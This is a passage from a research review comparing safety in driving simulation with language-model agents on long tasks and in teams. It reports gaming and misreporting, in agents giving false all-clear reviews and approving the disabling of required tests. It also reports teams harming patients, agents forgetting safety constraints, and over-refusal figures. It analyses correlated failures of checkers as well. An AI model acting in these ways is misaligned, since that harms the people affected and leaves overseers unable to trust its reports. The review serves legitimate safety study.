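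4. Combine these frequencies with the collision rates from step 2. Publish the forecasts, their uncertainty and the largest acceptable error.
5. Run each frozen policy 10,000 times at each of the three higher counts and compare the results with the forecasts.

Zhao and colleagues also recommend setting the acceptable error and the confidence level in advance. Their worked example, which compares near misses in simulation and on the road, allows a difference of two percentage points. For collisions, a limit on the ratio of the observed rate to the forecast is more useful, because a forecast of 0.1% would pass the two-point test even if the observed rate were 1%, ten times higher.

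Suppose a policy collides in 0.5% of runs with 10 vehicles, and the number of encounters grows in proportion to the number of other vehicles. The table shows the forecast collision rates, along with the rates if each encounter became 50% more dangerous.

| Vehicles | Forecast collision rate | Rate if encounters become 50% more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 2.1% | 3.2% |

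If the forecast were correct, each policy would have about 100 collisions in the calibration runs and 215 in the runs with 40 vehicles. With these counts, chance alone could make the measured rate differ from the forecast by about 27%. A true rate 50% above the forecast would be detected more than nine times out of ten.

If a forecast fails, researchers can replace the predicted encounter frequencies with those the learned policy experienced. If this removes the error, the policy handled each type of encounter as well as before but got into more of them. Any remaining error means the encounters themselves became more dangerous. Making the same forecast for the rule-based planner would help show whether the cause lies in the learned policy or in harder scenes. Researchers should also report progress and collisions per kilometre, since a policy that gets stuck in heavy traffic could otherwise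 appear safer than forecast because it barely moves.

A second version would enlarge the area along with the number of vehicles, to separate the effect of a larger scene from that of denser traffic. A third would keep the vehicle count at 10 and change only how the other drivers behave. If the forecast failed there too, that would show it can fail without crowding.

The main version needs 250,000 learned-policy runs, or about 3.3 billion steps summed over all vehicles. These would take about an hour at the million steps per second that Kazemkhani and colleagues reported for GPUDrive. Realistic traffic could take far longer to simulate. The learned traffic in the Leeds study took around ten hours to simulate one hour at a single junction. At that speed, the runs would take about 42,000 hours, though many could run in parallel.

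## What does the driving evidence imply for claims about scaling AI agents?

The driving evidence can't show whether language-model agents stay safe on longer tasks or in larger teams, but it does show what a test would have to measure. A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by editing files or sending messages. Direct experiments on such systems contradict each of these claims as a general rule, although some models lost no safety in some of the tests:

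1. A language-model agent found safe on short tasks stays safe on long ones.
2. Safety measured for one language-model agent holds for a team.
3. More capable models are safer in harder settings.

### Longer tasks

A language-model agent that is safe on short tasks may not be safe on long ones. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that use tools, found that unsafe behaviour often began only after several safe steps, so a test that stopped at the first response would have missed many failures. The effect was small for the strongest models and much larger for weaker ones.

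Part of any such increase comes from exposure, just as a longer drive offers more chances to crash. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios twice, limiting the exchanges between an automated attacker and the language-model agent to 4 and then to 10. In the category for instability over long tasks, the share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. If every exchange carried the same independent risk, 2.5 times as many exchanges would have raised it to about 92%. The smaller observed rise gives no sign that each exchange became more dangerous, though some runs may have ended before the tenth. The percentages also fit 22 and 28 runs out of 35, so the rise may come from only six scenarios.

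*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes how a language-model agent, without any attacker, can resume an earlier task but no longer follow the safety constraints that came with it. The Tartu driving policy can't forget a red light in this way, because its input includes the light's state at every step.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks get longer, and concludes that errors at different steps are positively correlated. Correlation alone can't explain the faster fall, because if each step has a fixed error rate and one error ruins the task, errors that cluster in the same runs leave more runs without errors than independent errors would. A likelier explanation is that an early mistake makes later ones more common, which is also how covariate shift harms a driving policy trained by imitation.

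Failures on long tasks are also less consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into a part that stays the same from run to run and a part that varies. The varying share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Errors did not necessarily become more common, but one run without failures is weak evidence that the next will also have none. In BLINDSPOT, repeated runs exposed additional failures in every model.

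In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared progress in driving with progress in other work. It used the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. This horizon was doubling every 2 to 6 months for software and reasoning tasks, but about every 20 months for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which still needs a human driver.

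The Tesla figure comes from the average distance between disengagements, when the human takes over. METR converted this distance to time and multiplied it by ln 2, about 0.69, to estimate how long half of all drives would last without a disengagement, assuming a constant failure rate. The data came from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may have used the system only where they expected it to work well. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead but lacked the data to include it.

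A long horizon can still carry a high risk. If disengagements come every ten hours on average, the 50% horizon is 6.9 hours, but the longest drive with a 99% chance of avoiding one is only six minutes. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons in other domains may be very different.

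### From one language-model agent to a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that "alignment does not compose by default", meaning that a team of well-behaved models won't necessarily behave as well as one. They gave single models and teams 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. The table shows how far the teams fell below single models on an ethics score from 0 to 1.

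| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals (10 tasks) | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Deciding whom to treat for sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. OpenAI's models showed no comparable gap, though GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked more closely at the sepsis and news tasks. Their teams had one project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model. In the sepsis task, the team writes a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it can't do both. Treatment costs $4,000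 and discharge costs $500, so the budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of them have sepsis, any program that keeps to the budget misses at least half the cases.

The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for single copies. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

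Nine-member teams of Mythos Preview tested the finished program less often than single copies did, even though any of the nine could have done so. They were also less likely to fix the harm when they found it. Across the five models, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves the safety of the whole to someone else.

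This statistical link doesn't prove causation, but an intervention supports a causal explanation. When the researchers told the manager to write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, teams returned to the single-copy level on the sepsis task. Having team members review one another's work didn't reliably do this, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap.

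These results partly reverse the pattern in driving, where a self-play policy was safest among copies of itself. In both language-model experiments, each team consisted of copies of a single model, so they don't show what happens with unfamiliar partners.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In its tests, leading models took over work in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record. They handled 81% of these cases correctly, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Most failures were in programming, where the cheat often stayed in the final code.

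### More teammates or more work?

No driving experiment seems to have separated the number of vehicles from the amount of interaction, but Wu and colleagues made a similar separation for language-model agents. In their test, each teammate submits a piece of code and a test log, and the model reviews and reports on the work. One teammate has deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden change. A *false all-clear* is a run in which the model left some logs unopened, did not report the deletion and still made a claim about every log. Each cell shows the number of false all-clears in 36 runs.

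| Model | 1 teammate | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers then varied the number of teammates and the number of logs separately for the two Claude models. The models gave false all-clears in 27 of 56 runs with 4 teammates and 16 logs, but in none of the 16 runs with 16 teammates and 4 logs. The amount of work therefore explains most of the decline. The rate was higher with 16 of each, at 41 of 56 runs, but a planned comparison found only a small difference that chance could explain.

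Whenever one of the five models opened the altered log, it reported the deletion, so the models missed it only when they hadn't opened that log. A driving policy can fail in a similar way when its capped list of neighbours omits a car, except that these models could have opened the remaining logs.

Teammates can also do harm by agreeing with one another. In another experiment, a teammate asked Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test. It approved in 18 of 81 runs when one teammate asked, and in 35, 39 and 35 runs when 4, 8 or 16 teammates backed the request. With 15 neutral teammates instead of supporters, it approved in 3 of 36. The approval rate roughly doubled once the request had support and then levelled off, so an exponent like $b$ would describe it poorly.

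GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved the request in 36 runs at each team size. By the same calculation as for collision-free driving tests, zero approvals in 36 runs is still compatible with an approval rate of up to 8%.

A simulated hospital emergency gave less regular results. The protocol forbade a fourth attempt to insert a breathing tube, but a teammate asked for one. GLM-5.3 allowed it in 7 of 36 runs when one teammate was behind the request and in 15 when sixteen were. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash allowed it in 2 runs with one teammate, 15 with four and 8 with sixteen.

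### Task success and safety

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest controlled comparison of language-model teams, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure but did not measure safety. Compared with a single language-model agent, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better on financial analysis, while a team whose members worked separately did 70.0% worse on a planning game. The researchers gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so each team member had less than a single agent.

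The same paper reports that teams of separate workers amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold, so the 17.2 figure would badly overstate the added risk.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the number of language-model agents from one to eight and uses filler text to keep the total input length fixed. Without this control, a decline in performance could come from the longer input rather than the additional agents.

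A lower completion rate on longer tasks also doesn't show that agents do more harm, since a model that gives up partway through may do no damage. In simulated physical tasks, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found that the success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 93% to 7% as the tasks grew longer.

A language-model agent can also look safe because it does not act. In the consulting tasks of Shen and colleagues, a refusal to write a proposal could earn a perfect ethics score, and single models refused more often than teams. Refusals explained about 22% of the ethics gap between the two for Opus 4.1. In BLINDSPOT, Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe completion rate of 4%, but it completed only 72% of the harmless tasks and had an over-refusal rate of 17%. Tests need to report harm and completion separately, as with collisions and progress in driving.

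### More capable models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its risk report on Mythos Preview that the model "appears to be the best-aligned model that we have released to date". It added that the model was much more capable than earlier ones and worked more autonomously. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. These claims are narrower than the claim that capable models are safer in harder settings.

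Anthropic points out that a better-behaved model can still be more dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison with a skilled mountain guide, who can take clients to more dangerous places. Total harm again depends on exposure, so if a new model causes half as much harm per task but people give it four times as many tasks, total harm doubles.

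In experiments on teams, the safety gap shows no steady trend with capability. Mythos Preview, the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news task, at 3 percentage points compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer who tested it only on the news task would have badly underestimated how large its safety gap could be.

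Hägele and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as models grew. On the hardest questions, they stayed about as variable or became more variable, though that trend was noisy.

### When language-model agents fail together

The pair-counting model, which treats pairs as independent, gave an 11.5% chance of a collision among 50 vehicles at a risk of 0.0001 per pair. If a single cause instead made all 1,225 pairs fail together, the chance of any failure would fall to 0.01%, but each failure would involve every pair. The average number of failed pairs would still be about 0.12 per run. Cars can't all collide with each other at once, but a false entry in a shared memory could mislead 50 language-model agents at the same time.

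Shared errors do the most damage when several models check the same work. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a simple formula for correlated errors. If a problem gets through only when all $n$ checkers miss it, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{all miss}) = \rho p + (1-\rho)p^n.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that one checker misses the problem, and $\rho$ is the chance that the checkers all succeed or fail together. The table uses $p$ = 10% and compares independent checkers ($\rho$ = 0) with checkers that have $\rho$ = 0.3.

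| Checkers | All miss, independent | All miss, correlated | At least one misses, independent | At least one misses, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 27% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 3.0% | 65% | 49% |

Adding seven checkers to the first three achieves almost nothing if their errors are correlated. But correlation also makes it less likely that at least one of them errs, which helps when a single mistake is enough to cause harm. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*.

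They also measured how often three copies of a model misjudged the same teammate. A single copy was wrong 32% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. All three copies were wrong together 16% and 9% of the time, whereas independent errors would have given 3.4% and 0.15%. Fitting the formula above to these figures gives a $\rho$ of about 0.44 for the weaker model and 0.82 for the stronger one. The stronger model was safer by both measures, but extra copies of it added less protection.

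Mixing models may not be enough to prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models are wrong together.

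Communication can strengthen the correlation between agents' results. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that models were often more likely to succeed or fail together when they debated or passed answers along a chain than when they worked separately. The size of the effect varied between benchmarks.

There is also evidence that redundancy can work well. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), voting among models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model, masked 36 of 37 individual failures. In one dataset, about three joint failures would be expected if the models failed independently, but there were none. Independent failures would produce that result about 5% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the models' errors offset one another.

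*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot test to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. Under the formula for correlated driving runs, 16 members whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.9 independent members, and adding more members can't raise that figure above 3.3. Developers should therefore report failure rates both per language-model agent and for the whole system, because nobody can predict the system's rate from the per-agent rate without knowing the correlation.

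### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A simulator can detect a collision from geometry, but identifying harm from language-model agents often requires judgement. In the hospital test, human readers confirmed only 90 of the 104 runs that an automatic check had flagged. Shen and colleagues found a clear ethics gap between consulting proposals from single models and those from teams, but its size was 0.34 when people rated the proposals and 0.43 when a language model did.

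Vehicles also interact locally, whereas language-model agents can communicate at any distance. A manager who deals separately with eight programmers has eight links, while a group chat among all nine has 36. In the sepsis task, the group chat partly restored safety for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, although it should have made the teams less safe if each link only added risk. Messages can spread warnings as well as mistakes, though Wu and colleagues also cite a real incident in which language-model agents communicated and joined an attack.

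Shared rules protect a team that divides up its work less than they protect independent drivers. Under the ideal conditions of a control barrier function, no vehicles collide if each one follows the rule for its own surroundings. In the sepsis task, every programmer could complete its part correctly and the finished program could still miss half the patients. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that existing ways to constrain single language-model agents don't certify the system those agents form. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment helped by taking responsibility for the finished program, a job that has no equivalent among independent drivers.
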